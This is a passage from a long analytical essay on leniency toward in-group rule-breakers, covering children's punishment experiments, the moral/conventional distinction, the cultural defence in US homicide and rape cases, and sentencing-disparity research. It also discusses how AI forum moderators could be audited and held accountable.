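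Six-year-olds and eight-year-olds were both more lenient towards a selfish member of their own team. The six-year-olds also punished selfishness more harshly when the victim was a teammate, but the eight-year-olds did not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Group membership and adolescents' third-party punishment*, found a similar pattern in 306 adolescents aged 12 to 15, who punished strangers more harshly than classmates. The difference was especially marked among boys.

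The blue and yellow teams had no norms of their own about sharing sweets, so leniency towards a teammate was favouritism.

*Decisions and mechanisms of intergroup bias in children's third-party punishment* (Gonzalez-Gadea, Dominguez and Petroni, 2022) found the opposite bias in 124 children aged 6 to 11, who preferentially punished selfish members of their own group. The researchers call this in-group policing. It weakened with age and had disappeared by 10 or 11.

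An experiment by Daniel Yudkin, Jay Van Bavel and Marjorie Rhodes found that young children can be biased against either outsiders or members of their own group. According to Neuroscience News' *Young children willing to punish misbehavior, even at personal cost*, children watched a video of a girl tearing up someone else's drawing, and could then stop her from using a slide by giving it up themselves. Three- and four-year-olds were more than twice as likely to punish her when she belonged to a different museum. When they wore a sheriff's badge, they punished her more if she belonged to their own museum. Five- and six-year-olds showed neither bias.

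Tearing up a drawing is similar to what the puppets did in Schmidt and colleagues' property tasks, where the violator's group made no detectable difference. Children may protest impartially but become partial when they have to give something up to punish, or the samples may have been too small to settle the question. Either way, a badge was enough to reverse the bias, so these experiments don't show one natural rule for treating insiders and outsiders.

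### Can the moral and conventional distinction mark the limit?

Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest a simple way to limit group-relative sanctioning. An enforcer could apply a group's own norms to matters of convention but ignore the group's norms when an act breaks a moral norm, meaning a norm against harming or wronging others. This would work only if people can tell the two kinds of norm apart and draw the line between them in the right place.

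In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed the standard test for whether people treat a norm as moral or conventional, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains. An interviewer describes an act, such as pushing a child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. If the person says yes, the interviewer asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school in another country. People who answer yes to both follow-up questions treat the norm as moral, and those who answer no to both treat it as conventional. People tend to justify their answers by mentioning harm, justice or rights in the first case, and custom, authority or social order in the second. Most children answer in this way by their fourth birthday. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional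 Transgressions* cites evidence that three-year-olds also protest when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it opts out of a conventional one.

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) pointed out that nearly all the harmful acts in these studies came from the schoolyard. They gave 1,635 adults online a wider range of cases. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK.

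| Harmful act | OK when authority allows it | OK when authority forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in commando training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many participants evidently judged a harmful act differently when it was permitted. They were also much more willing to accept the whipping of a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago than if it happened in 2004. If these answers reflect how people think about harm in general, then people don't think "moral" norms apply everywhere regardless of local rules.

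But the results are less damaging than they first appear. A teacher who spanks a pupil against the principal's orders also breaks the law, so some participants may have been condemning the disobedience. And more than three-quarters of participants still rejected whipping, prisoner abuse or hair-pulling when an authority allowed it.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found in *Moral Parochialism and Contextual Contingency Across Seven Societies* that people judged harmful acts less severely when they happened long ago or far away, and concluded that moral condemnation mainly reflects local concerns. Piazza and Sousa (2016) objected in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, and Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that the criticism missed their point. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* considers it an open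 question whether Turiel's test picks out moral judgments at all. The philosopher David Sackris doubts in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that moral judgments are a distinctive kind. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* reports that people regard norms against harm as the most deeply internalised but don't sharply divide moral from social norms.

A forum would have trouble applying the distinction even if the test worked perfectly, because groups disagree about which norms are moral. In the 1980s, Richard Shweder and colleagues asked Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and Americans about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with it, but the Indian participants considered it a serious moral transgression. Turiel and colleagues replied that both groups were concerned with harm but disagreed about the facts.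 The Indian participants believed that fish would excite the widow's sexual appetite, which might lead her to offend her husband's spirit and bring great suffering. But Berniūnas and colleagues later found people who described an act as harmless and still judged it wrong whatever the local rules, so Turiel's reply doesn't cover every case.

Suppose the forum ignores group norms whenever an act is "moral". If it accepts each group's own classification, any group that sincerely regards its rules about diet or blasphemy as moral can have them enforced on everyone. If it uses the majority's classification, the majority gets the same power. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* warns against the related mistake of assuming that a judgment is correct because it is moral rather than a matter of etiquette. Someone brought up to despise outsiders may make judgments that pass Turiel's test for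 a moral judgment but are still wrong.

So the psychological distinction can't draw the line by itself. In a study, Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin make a more useful distinction between acts that are harmful in themselves and acts that harm people only because of existing norms. Their test is whether the act would still be harmful if everyone in the community accepted it. Torturing a puppy would still be harmful, but wearing pyjamas to school wouldn't. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, an article in the journal *Mind* with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, similarly proposes distinguishing judgments by the role that social practices play in grounding them.

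Publishing someone's home address endangers them even if the poster's whole community does it for fun, so a moderator shouldn't count the community's norms. Such acts belong on a common floor, a set of prohibitions that the forum enforces on everyone. The word in the two users' posts is different because it hurts only people who have learned to hear it as an insult, so the norms of speaker and listener are at least relevant.

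One remaining problem is that a harm that depends on convention is still a harm, and a recipient who has learned to hear an insult really does feel insulted. The question therefore shows where group norms may count, but not whether they should prevail. A second problem is that the forum has to decide which claims about harm to believe, including claims about widows and spirits. It can ask for evidence that people outside the group can check, but that standard is itself contested, and some groups will reasonably feel that it favours the majority.

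### Objections and replies

The third person was hurt whichever user sent the word, and never agreed to live by either user's norms. Victims can fairly complain if their protection depends on who harmed them. The forum can best answer that complaint by separating what it owes the victim from what it imposes on the violator. It can remove both posts and uphold both complaints while suspending only the second user. The eight-year-olds in the *Harvard Gazette*'s account made a cruder version of this separation. They treated victims from both teams alike but went easier on selfish teammates. Their leniency was unfair, but it shows that concern for victims and leniency towards violators can vary independently.

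This reply works for leniency based on ignorance or upbringing. It fails if the forum decides that the community's approval means there was no violation, because the forum then rejects the complaint too. Only the argument from meaning can justify that outcome, and anyone making it has to show that the message wasn't an insult between these two people. The moderator then owes the recipient an explanation of the misunderstanding.

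Another objection is that groups rarely agree about their own norms, as disputes over reclaimed slurs illustrate. An outsider who enforces "the community's norm" may be taking one faction's side. This objection is weaker against the arguments about individuals, because whether the first user knew the rule or meant the word kindly doesn't depend on their community agreeing. It is stronger against the argument from self-government, which requires a consensus or at least a recognised way of settling the matter. If the community has reached no decision, an outsider has none to respect, and the forum can apply its own rule.

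Leniency can also be condescending, because excusing people on account of their culture may imply that they can't control themselves or that nobody expects better of people like them. In Schmidt and colleagues' game tasks, children corrected the puppet from their own group and mostly let the outsider carry on. Correction can be a sign of belonging, so users whom moderators never correct may conclude that the moderators don't regard them as full members of the forum.

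But some grounds for leniency aren't insulting in this way. A moderator who says "You probably didn't know this rule" or "we can see you meant it kindly" credits the user with good faith, and can say either to anyone. Saying "Your upbringing makes this hard for you" is much riskier. The forum would do better to let users raise that point themselves than to infer it from a name or a dialect.

Finally, leniency weakens the incentive to learn shared rules. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a user who never learns the rules will break them *n* times, each violation brings a sanction that costs the user *s*, and learning the rules takes effort worth *k*. A user who cares only about these costs will learn the rules if

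*k* < *ns*.

If the forum reduces every sanction for that user's group by a fraction *d*, the condition becomes *k* < (1 − *d*)*ns*. If it reduces only the first sanction, the condition is *k* < (*n* − *d*)*s*. For a user who would break the rules ten times, halving every sanction halves the incentive to learn, while halving only the first lowers it by 5%.

Real users are less calculating, and moderators miss many violations. But the comparison suggests a good reply to the objection, which is to end leniency once the moderator has explained the rule. Fair notice doesn't justify leniency beyond that point, though a deeply ingrained habit may justify a little more patience. A permanent reduction in penalties would need support from the argument for self-government, which on a shared forum mostly favours the forum's own rule.

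## The cultural defence in criminal law

In 1888, a federal court in California let four Native American men plead guilty to manslaughter instead of murder for killing a doctor of their own tribe on the Tule River reservation. About 20 of the doctor's patients had died, members of the tribe believed he was poisoning them, and a council had decided that the four should kill him. Taylor recounts in *Paying Attention to the Little Man Behind the Curtain* (1998) that the court discussed the men's customs and "superstition" before accepting the plea.

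Lawyers now call this kind of argument a cultural defence. It uses a defendant's cultural background to excuse a crime or reduce the charge or sentence. The name is misleading because, as the law professor Lee explains in *Cultural Convergence*, no official body in the United States has recognized a separate defence of culture. Defendants instead use evidence about their culture to support defences open to everyone. Most of these defendants fail, because the judge excludes the evidence as irrelevant or the jury finds it unpersuasive.

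### How culture enters a criminal case

Serious crimes usually require a particular state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, and evidence about culture may show that the defendant lacked it. *Delimiting the Culture Defense* (Donovan and Garth, 2007) describes an imaginary case in which someone eats apples from a neighbour's tree because it has never occurred to them that a person could own such a thing. If theft requires knowingly taking another person's property, this may not be theft. In *People v. Wu*, a California appeal court applied similar reasoning to a homicide. Helen Wu had strangled her nine-year-old son and then tried to kill herself. The court reversed her murder conviction in 1991 because the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that they could consider her Chinese background when deciding her mental state. At her retrial, she was convicted of voluntary manslaughter and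 sentenced to 11 years.

Under the provocation defence, a defendant who kills intentionally after losing self-control may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder if there was a reasonable explanation for the loss of control. Cultural evidence can explain why an event that seems trivial to jurors was devastating to the defendant. In 1986, New York's highest court ordered a new trial for May Aphaylath, a Laotian refugee who had stabbed his wife to death after an ex-boyfriend telephoned her. The trial judge had excluded testimony from experts on Laotian culture and on the stress of adapting to American life. Aphaylath then pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

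Some lawyers go further and argue insanity or diminished responsibility, meaning that a mental condition short of insanity kept the defendant from forming the required intent. Culture fits these defences badly, because a defendant who says that people in their community normally do something cannot easily also claim that doing it was a sign of a disordered mind. Coleman, who opposes the cultural defence, makes this criticism in *Culture, Cloaked in Mens Rea* and quotes two supporters of the defence who agree.

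In most American jurisdictions, an honest and reasonable belief that the other person consented is a defence to rape. Defendants have therefore offered evidence that their culture led them to misunderstand a refusal.

A few cases depend on what an act meant. In *State v. Kargar* (1996), Maine had charged a father with gross sexual assault for the way he kissed his son. The statute covered the act, but he intended it as ordinary affection, in keeping with his culture. The court dismissed the case under a law that allows dismissal when the legislature never meant to prohibit the conduct.

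Culture can also influence which plea a prosecutor accepts and what sentence a judge chooses, even if the case never goes to trial. Prosecutors and judges have wide discretion in these decisions, so it can be hard to tell how much difference culture made.

Fair notice is a weaker argument in court than on an online forum, because ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. Lawyers therefore have to present a defendant's unfamiliarity with American norms as evidence about something else, usually intent. An Alaska court explained the limit on cultural evidence in *Ha v. State* (1995). Ha had shot another Vietnamese man in the back and claimed self-defence. The court would allow evidence about Vietnamese culture if it helped jurors apply the ordinary law of self-defence by judging how ready the dead man had been to kill Ha. But it would not make an exception to that law for people whose culture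 encourages vendettas. Such an exception would have replaced the ordinary rule with the group's own, which is group-relative sanctioning in the full sense.

### People v. Kimura

On 29 January 1985, Fumiko Kimura, a Japanese immigrant in California, walked into the sea at Santa Monica with her four-year-old son and six-month-old daughter. She had learned of her husband's affair and meant all three to die. Rescuers saved her, but both children drowned. Prosecutors charged her with two counts of first-degree murder.

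Kimura's defenders said that she had attempted *oyako-shinjū*, or parent–child suicide, which they described as an accepted response in Japan to the shame of a husband's infidelity. On this view, a mother who has decided to die also kills her children to spare them life without her. More than 25,000 people signed petitions asking for leniency. According to Skowron (2023), in *Balancing Liberal Ideals with the Use of a Cultural Defense*, the prosecutor believed that the facts met the definition of first-degree murder but took Kimura's culture into account and accepted a plea to voluntary manslaughter. The judge sentenced her to a year in jail, which she had already served, and five years' probation with psychiatric counselling.

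Her case rested on culpability. According to Sing's *Culture as Sameness*, the defence accepted that she may have known the law of murder perfectly well, but argued that her upbringing left her unable to act on that knowledge. Arguments about notice or the meaning of the act could not have helped her, because everyone knew that killing children was forbidden and the children died whatever the act meant to her.

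It is doubtful that the norm existed in the form her defenders described. Held and Fontaine, in *On the Boundaries of Culture as an Affirmative Defense*, point out that *oyako-shinjū* is illegal in Japan, though courts there often don't punish it. They quote a doctor at a Tokyo counselling centre who wrote that psychologically healthy Japanese people would not consider it a solution to their problems. Lee, however, mentions a study in which 14% of well-adjusted Japanese women said they would have done what such a mother did. Even 14% suggests a minority view. Kimura's despair may have been a good reason for leniency, but a court could have recognized it without deciding what Japanese culture permits.

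### People v. Chen

Dong Lu Chen, who had come from China at age fifty, killed his wife, Jian Wan Chen, by hitting her on the head eight times with a claw hammer. She had told him she was seeing another man. In 1988, Justice Edward Pincus tried him for murder in Brooklyn, without a jury.

The defence called Burton Pasternak, an American anthropologist who had done fieldwork in China. Pasternak testified that a Chinese husband would react to adultery more violently than an American one, because the affair would show that he had lost control of his wife. He also testified that a husband in China might threaten to kill an unfaithful wife but that the community would usually stop him. Chen's lawyer argued that Chen had no such community in New York and had never formed an intention to kill. Under cross-examination, Pasternak could not recall a single case of a man in China killing his wife for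 adultery. The prosecution called no expert. The assistant district attorney later said that nobody in the office had imagined the judge would believe this "anthropological hocus-pocus".

Pincus believed it. He convicted Chen of second-degree manslaughter, a reckless killing, and sentenced him to five years' probation. He said he would have had to convict a man raised in America of first-degree manslaughter, even a man from the Chinese American community. He also worried that imprisoning Chen would harm his daughters' marriage prospects.

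The main argument was again about culpability, since Pincus thought Chen's culture had made him "crack more easily". But the defence also relied on an argument about meaning, that raising the hammer was a threat neighbours in China would have known how to interpret. Eight blows are hard to explain as a threat. Coleman adds that provocation could only have reduced murder to first-degree manslaughter, because a provoked killer still intends to kill or seriously injure. If Chen had expected a rescue as he struck, he would have been delusional, and the logical verdict would have been an acquittal. Neither account supports a finding of recklessness. *Chen* is the clearest example of group-relative sanctioning among the three cases because, by the judge's own account, a defendant with a different background would have received a more serious conviction for the same act.

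### People v. Moua

The Hmong are an ethnic group from the highlands of Laos and neighbouring countries. In 1985, Kong Moua, a 23-year-old Hmong man, took a 19-year-old Hmong student from her college dormitory in Fresno, California, to a relative's home and had sex with her despite her protests. Prosecutors charged him with kidnapping and rape.

Moua said he had been following *zij poj niam*, or marriage by capture, a custom in which the man takes the woman to his family's home and she protests to prove her virtue. He claimed that he therefore honestly believed she consented. The prosecutors let him plead guilty to false imprisonment, a lesser offence. Shen (2024), in *The Current Cultural Defense Framework*, reports a sentence of 120 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, while Lee puts the jail term at three months and describes the money as restitution.

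Moua claimed to have understood her "no" as part of a ceremony. The custom could explain how a man might make that mistake, but it couldn't show that this woman, a college student in California, was taking part in any ceremony. The evidence for the custom was also weak. Moua's lawyer submitted a 22-page pamphlet on Hmong dating and marriage that, according to Shen, never mentioned marriage by capture. The judge nevertheless said that a refugee from another culture need not receive the punishment that an American kidnapper and rapist would. That remark goes well beyond excusing a mistake about consent, since it would also favour a refugee who had fully understood the refusal.

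### The case for a formal defence

Supporters think defendants like these should not have to depend on a sympathetic prosecutor. A 1986 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *The Cultural Defense in the Criminal Law*, was an early and influential statement of this view. Sing cites it for two aims, fitting justice to the individual and upholding cultural pluralism. Skowron reports that, according to the note, a newcomer may break the law only because she doesn't know it, or because her native culture's values compel her to. The note also warned that refusing a formal defence could look like contempt for a minority's values.

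The political scientist Alison Dundes Renteln developed the idea in a 2004 book, *The Cultural Defense*. *Defendants of Culture*, a review of the book by Howes (2005), describes her starting point as enculturation, the process by which a culture disposes people to act in certain ways, often without their noticing. Courts commonly ask how a "reasonable person" would have behaved. Renteln argues that this person is just a typical member of the majority, so minorities can't use the provocation defence on equal terms. She would require judges to consider cultural evidence in every case but let them decide its weight. In a homicide case, culture could be a partial excuse that leads to conviction for a lesser offence.

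Renteln proposes three questions to screen out false claims. Is the person a member of the group? Does the group have the tradition? Did the tradition influence the person's act? The three cases show how important the second and third questions are.

| Case | Membership | Tradition | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimura* | Yes | The practice existed, but many Japanese rejected it | Plausible, though despair or illness might explain the act without it |
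| *Chen* | Yes | Doubtful, since the expert could name no example | Doubtful, since jealousy might explain the act |
| *Moua* | Yes | The custom existed, but the evidence in court was poor | Disputed, since Moua had an obvious motive to claim it |

Group membership is the easiest of the test's questions to answer and the least informative. The test also includes no question about the victim. Renteln considered whether the defence should be available when the victim comes from a different culture, but *Moua* shows that belonging to the same culture isn't enough, because a woman may know a custom and not want to take part in it.

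Renteln would not let culture affect the outcome when this would cause irreparable harm to others, such as death or permanent disfigurement. Read strictly, this limit would exclude every homicide and leave no room for her partial excuse. Perhaps she means that courts should never permit practices that cause such harm but may blame a person less for having followed one.

Donovan and Garth would add two conditions to Renteln's test. The defendant's home culture should regard the act as serving social rather than personal goals, and the defendant should be someone who presumably could not have known that it was criminal. The second condition is close to fair notice and would exclude all three defendants if, as seems likely, they knew that killing and abduction were crimes. Donovan and Garth also expect the defence to weaken with lifelong exposure to the majority's norms. Their version is narrower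 than Renteln's and easier to defend, because it excuses only people who made an honest mistake about what was allowed.

Held and Fontaine doubt that any group standard can work. If a court uses the norms of "the Japanese", it imposes them on a defendant who may not share them, which is what the defence should prevent. If it narrows the group until everyone in it agrees with the defendant, acquittal is almost certain. This is a serious problem for Renteln's culturally specific reasonable person, but less so for evidence about what one defendant knew or intended, which doesn't require a group standard. Held and Fontaine would keep a narrow exception for minor offences by people who had no notice of the law and no suspicion that the criminal law covered such acts.

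### Victims inside the group

The victims in the three cases were one defendant's wife, another's acquaintance and two small children, all from the defendant's own family or community. Coleman bases her main objection on this pattern. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, and she argues that this includes protection from crime. If killing an immigrant's wife brings a lighter punishment than killing someone else's, the law protects immigrant women less. Coleman calls this problem the liberals' dilemma because people who want to respect minority cultures usually also want to protect women and children, and here they may be unable to do both.

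The objection is very strong against *Chen* but weaker against evidence that actually bears on intent. Courts punish a careless driver who kills someone less than a murderer, and nobody infers that the driver's victim mattered less. If cultural evidence proves that a death was accidental, a lighter punishment is no more insulting to that victim than to the driver's. So Coleman's argument applies when a court accepts that the defendant had the guilty state of mind and reduces the punishment anyway.

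Sing answers a second part of her argument, that the defence discriminates against defendants who have no minority culture to invoke. He replies that provocation is already the majority's own cultural defence, since it grew out of Anglo-American sympathy for men who killed over adultery. In his view, the real inequality would be to let only majority defendants explain their passions. Coleman answers that husbands kill unfaithful wives in every culture, and that Chen could have pleaded provocation without any anthropologist. She seems right about Chen. Sing's reply better fits a case in which an outsider would not understand the insult. Even then, courts could instead restore equality by ending leniency for jealous husbands of every background. Renteln herself regards abolishing provocation as one acceptable solution.

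The legal scholar Leti Volpp proposed a different test, which would consider whether the defendant was oppressed. Coleman reports that Volpp opposed using culture to defend Chen, who dominated his victim, but supported using it informally for women like Helen Wu. Volpp's test protects wives better than Renteln's does. But Wu's victim was a nine-year-old boy, who had even less power than she did, so a rule designed to help subordinated people also has to consider whom they hurt.

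### Deterrence and stereotypes

A lighter sentence may also encourage more crime. Sing cites a report about a battered Chinese woman whose husband told her he could now do anything to her, after he heard that another man had received a lenient sentence for killing his wife. This is one anecdote, so it isn't evidence of how common that reaction was, but it shows that an abuser can use such a sentence as a threat.

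Supporters have offered several replies. Renteln holds that punishment exists mainly to give people what they deserve, so deterrence comes second. The legal scholar Daina Chiu suggested that immigrants who see courts respect their customs may adapt faster, which could reduce crime. This is possible, but the opposite is just as easy to imagine, so the suggestion would need evidence. Sing replies more convincingly that the law already accepts some loss of deterrence when it excuses people who acted under duress or provocation. But this justifies a discount only for people who were less to blame, not one based on group membership alone.

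Cultural evidence can also harm people outside the case. In *Chen*, the judge's leniency depended on accepting that Chinese men are especially prone to violence against their wives, a generalisation that covered millions of men who had never hurt anyone. People rarely blame American culture when a white American man kills his wife. Volpp dismissed Pasternak's account as the anthropologist's "own American fantasy", and argued more generally that cultures are neither uniform nor fixed. Volpp's *Feminism versus Multiculturalism* traces the belief that minority cultures oppress women more than Western ones do partly to colonialism, and warns that this belief hides how much violence there is within the United States.

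Courts could exclude all cultural evidence, but that would also exclude good evidence that some defendants have. The law professor Holly Maguigan proposes instead that prosecutors present their own evidence, to show judges and juries that members of a culture disagree about male dominance. Shen similarly proposes that courts consider the resistance and reform movements within a culture before accepting that a sexist norm authentically represents it. Both proposals would have improved *Chen*, where no witness spoke for Chinese people who condemn wife-killing.

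Prosecutors can misuse culture too. In a Minnesota rape case, *State v. Vue* (2000), they called a white police officer to explain why a Hmong woman had delayed reporting the defendant. The officer, who had no academic training in Hmong culture and relied on casual contacts with Hmong people, testified that the culture was male-dominated and that women were expected to suffer in silence. An appeal court held that the trial court should not have allowed this testimony. Howes explains that it described older Hmong people who had trouble with English, whereas the woman was educated and bilingual, and that it made the defendant look like a member of a guilty class. The court concluded that Minnesota's criminal code should be blind to culture. Howes argues instead that the court needed a more detailed account of how Hmong people differ from one another. If a court can't get such an account, ignoring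 a cultural claim may well be safer than accepting a crude version of it.

### Why some cultural claims succeed

Most cultural claims fail. Lee argues that the successful ones resemble the majority's own norms, including sexist and racist ones that the majority no longer likes to admit. She calls this cultural convergence.

Her explanation fits the three cases fairly well. American courts have long treated a husband's rage at adultery as a reason to reduce murder to manslaughter, and some states once treated killing a wife caught in the act as no crime. Most American women who kill their young children are also convicted of manslaughter. Coleman had compared Kimura with Susan Smith, an American mother who received a life sentence in 1995 for drowning her two sons. Lee replies that Smith never tried to die with her children, and that Smith's sentence was the unusual one. Plea bargains like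 Moua's are also common when a man says he misunderstood a woman he knew.

The political theorist Sarah Song reaches a similar conclusion in *Majority Norms, Multiculturalism, and Gender Equality* (2005), arguing that scholars have overlooked how majority and minority cultures influence each other. She finds a "striking congruence" between their norms about relations between the sexes, which helps to explain why courts are often receptive to stories of sexual betrayal. In a later book, Song treats gender equality as an important limit on accommodating minorities, and recommends settling such conflicts through democratic dialogue between cultures. Her limit also applies to the majority, so a judge who rejects a Chinese norm of male honour can't consistently keep an American one.

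The evidence for convergence is suggestive at best. Lee drew her cases from legal scholarship, which tends to cover notorious ones, and she did not count how often familiar and unfamiliar claims succeed. Two Hmong men in Minnesota were convicted of rape in the early 1990s despite testimony about cultural attitudes that resembled American ones. In *Kargar*, the father won although most Americans would have found his behaviour strange. Few successful claims would count against the thesis anyway, because when Lee can find no matching majority norm, as with black defendants who say that racism drove them to violence, she argues that the verdict matched a majority stereotype instead.

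Even a modest tendency of this kind would matter, because a rule offered to every group might then help only some of them. Suppose two defendants can prove equally well that a norm of their community shaped what they did, but the judge believes only the first because the first norm is familiar and the second seems bizarre. The judge has then treated them differently for a reason that has nothing to do with blame, even though the formal rule is the same for both. The first defendant also needed the defence less, since someone with a familiar motive, such as a jealous husband, can plead ordinary provocation. A defendant whose motive makes no sense to the jury has nothing else to rely on.

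Convergence also does not benefit the successful group as a whole. Chen's sentence helped him, but women in his community learned from it that a judge might regard violence against them as part of their culture.

### Where the law stands

In 2023, Skowron found that the United States still had no formal cultural defence, and she opposed creating one. She would let courts weigh culture case by case as one fact about the defendant's state of mind. Held and Fontaine want legislatures to state explicitly that cultural difference alone excuses nobody. No special rule governs whether judges admit cultural evidence, and the usual test is relevance. In 1991, a federal appeal court said that expert testimony on culture is admissible when it is relevant and not unfairly prejudicial. Judges apply these standards so differently that Renteln and a co-author described the outcome as "the luck of the draw".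 Shen complained in 2024 that American criminal courts still had no effective way to check whether a cultural claim was authentic.

### What carries over to an AI enforcer

An AI moderator can adopt the distinction in *Ha* between using a group's norms as evidence and letting them replace the ordinary rule. It also faces the danger of convergence. If it was trained mainly on majority text, it could accept an excuse because the excuse is familiar. Auditors could check for this by writing pairs of excuses backed by equally good evidence, one drawing on a well-known culture and the other on an obscure one, and comparing how often the moderator accepts each.

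AI moderation does not automatically include the safeguards of a trial. Cross-examination exposed the weakness of Pasternak's testimony, although the judge ignored that weakness. An AI moderator that relies on its own idea of a culture acts as both expert witness and judge, and nobody questions its account of the culture unless the designers arrange it. They could have a second model argue the other side, but a copy of the same model would probably make the same mistakes about the culture. A member of the community would be a better check, provided that members who disagree can also give their views.

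Critics could challenge the reasoning in *Chen* in detail because Justice Pincus had stated it in public. A moderation system has no such judge, so if it adjusts a suspension for culture, it should record which norm it relied on, the evidence for that norm and how much it changed the suspension. The company should also name a person who answers for the decision. Users need an appeal to someone who can review that record afresh. In *Aphaylath* and *Wu*, appeal courts accepted cultural evidence that trial judges had wrongly ignored, and in *Vue* an appeal court rejected a crude stereotype.

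However, two of the three cases, *Kimura* and *Moua*, ended in plea bargains, so no court tested the claims about Japanese or Hmong custom at trial. Most moderation decisions are likely to resemble those bargains more than trials, because they are quick and few people will contest them. A forum that lets culture affect its sanctions therefore can't rely on appeals alone to find mistakes, and would also need to review a random sample of the adjusted decisions.

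## How sentencing research separates warranted from unwarranted disparity

A reviewer who samples a forum's culturally adjusted decisions will find people who posted the same word and received different sanctions. The forum intended some of those differences, while others come from error or prejudice, and the reviewer can't tell them apart from the outcomes alone. Sentencing researchers have worked on this problem for half a century. A disparity is a difference in sanctions between people, and it is unwarranted when no relevant difference between their cases explains it.

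### Three gaps

Complaints about unequal sentences may refer to any of three gaps. The judge gap is the difference between the sentences that different judges would give in the same case. The raw gap is the difference between two groups' average sentences. The controlled gap is that difference when researchers compare only people with the same offence and criminal record.

An imaginary court shows how these can come apart. It sentences 100 burglars from group A and 100 from group B. Twenty of the A burglars and 60 of the B burglars have an earlier conviction. Two judges each take half of the cases of every type, and neither cares which group a burglar belongs to. Judge Mild gives 10 months to a burglar with no record and 22 to one with a record, while Judge Strict gives 14 and 26. On average, then, a burglar gets 12 months without a record and 24 with one, so

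average for A = 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 14.4 months,

average for B = 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 24 = 19.2 months.

The first row of the table gives the gaps in this court, and the other rows change how the judges behave.

| Court | Judge gap (months) | Controlled gap (months) | Raw gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| A guideline fixes 12 months without a record and 24 with one | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
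| Both judges follow the guideline but add 3 months for group B | 0 | 3 | 7.8 |
| The judges ignore records; Mild always gives 13 months and Strict 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The guideline ends the disagreement between the judges but leaves the raw gap unchanged. Judges who agree perfectly may share a prejudice. In the last court, the two groups do equally well on average, but each burglar's sentence still depends on which judge they get.

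### Fifty judges and the same files

In the early 1970s, American federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and appeal courts had almost no power to review their choice. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked this system in his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*. Wright, in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, calls him the Thomas Paine of the revolution that followed. Frankel thought that so much discretion was "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claimed to follow the rule of law, and that tailoring sentences to individuals conflicted with equality and consistency. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, recount his example of judges who gave draft evaders the maximum sentence while others gave almost no prison time to people who had broken the law on principle. Frankel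 objected to this inconsistency regardless of which judges were right.

Frankel then helped to organise a test of how much judges disagreed. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) report that 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont received the same files by post and wrote back with sentences. Twenty of the files were real presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the offence and the offender. The organisers had picked familiar types of case and changed the names. Since every judge read the same files, differences between cases couldn't explain their disagreements.

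In one extortion and racketeering case, the most severe sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the least severe was 3 years. Twelve judges gave at least 15 years and another twelve gave 8 years or less, so the spread wasn't due to a few eccentric judges. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the person to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five most severe and five least severe sentences.

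A general tendency to be harsh or lenient explains the disparity for only about three of the 50 judges. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in 13 cases and found that 29 of them had an average rank within three places of the middle. Yet 26 of those 29 were among the ten most severe judges in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Each judge may have followed a sensible policy consistently, but the policies differed. Experienced judges disagreed about as much as new ones.

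The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, so they may have decided less carefully than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought this had exaggerated the disagreement only slightly, if at all, because the spread was similar when experienced judges sentenced familiar offences. Parole is a more serious problem, because a parole board decided when prisoners went home. Anderson and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent disagreement to the judges' different assumptions about how much of a sentence the person would serve. Two judges who both wanted a robber to spend four years in prison might have written down six years and twelve years. But different assumptions about parole can't explain why one judge chose prison and another chose probation.

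The design also can't detect a prejudice that every judge shares. If all 50 had added three months for members of one group, the extra months would not have shown up as disagreement about any file. Partridge and Eldridge deliberately left such bias out of their definition of disparity, which covers only differences between judges.

### Judges who receive cases by lot

Frankel wanted binding rules, and in 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write them. Its guidelines took effect in November 1987. They consist mainly of a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the offender's criminal history on the other. Each box gives a range of sentences, with the top about 25% above the bottom. Judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons, such as a prosecutor's request to reward a defendant who had helped convict others.

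Anderson and colleagues tested whether the guidelines had brought judges closer together. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so over time each judge in an office should receive a similar mix of defendants. If one judge's average sentence is still longer, the judge is probably the reason. For two judges in the same office, the measure is

*D* = (harsher judge's average − more lenient judge's average) / overall average.

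Using 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993, Anderson and colleagues estimated that two typical judges' average sentence lengths differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. In 1988–93, after the guidelines, the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had grown longer overall.

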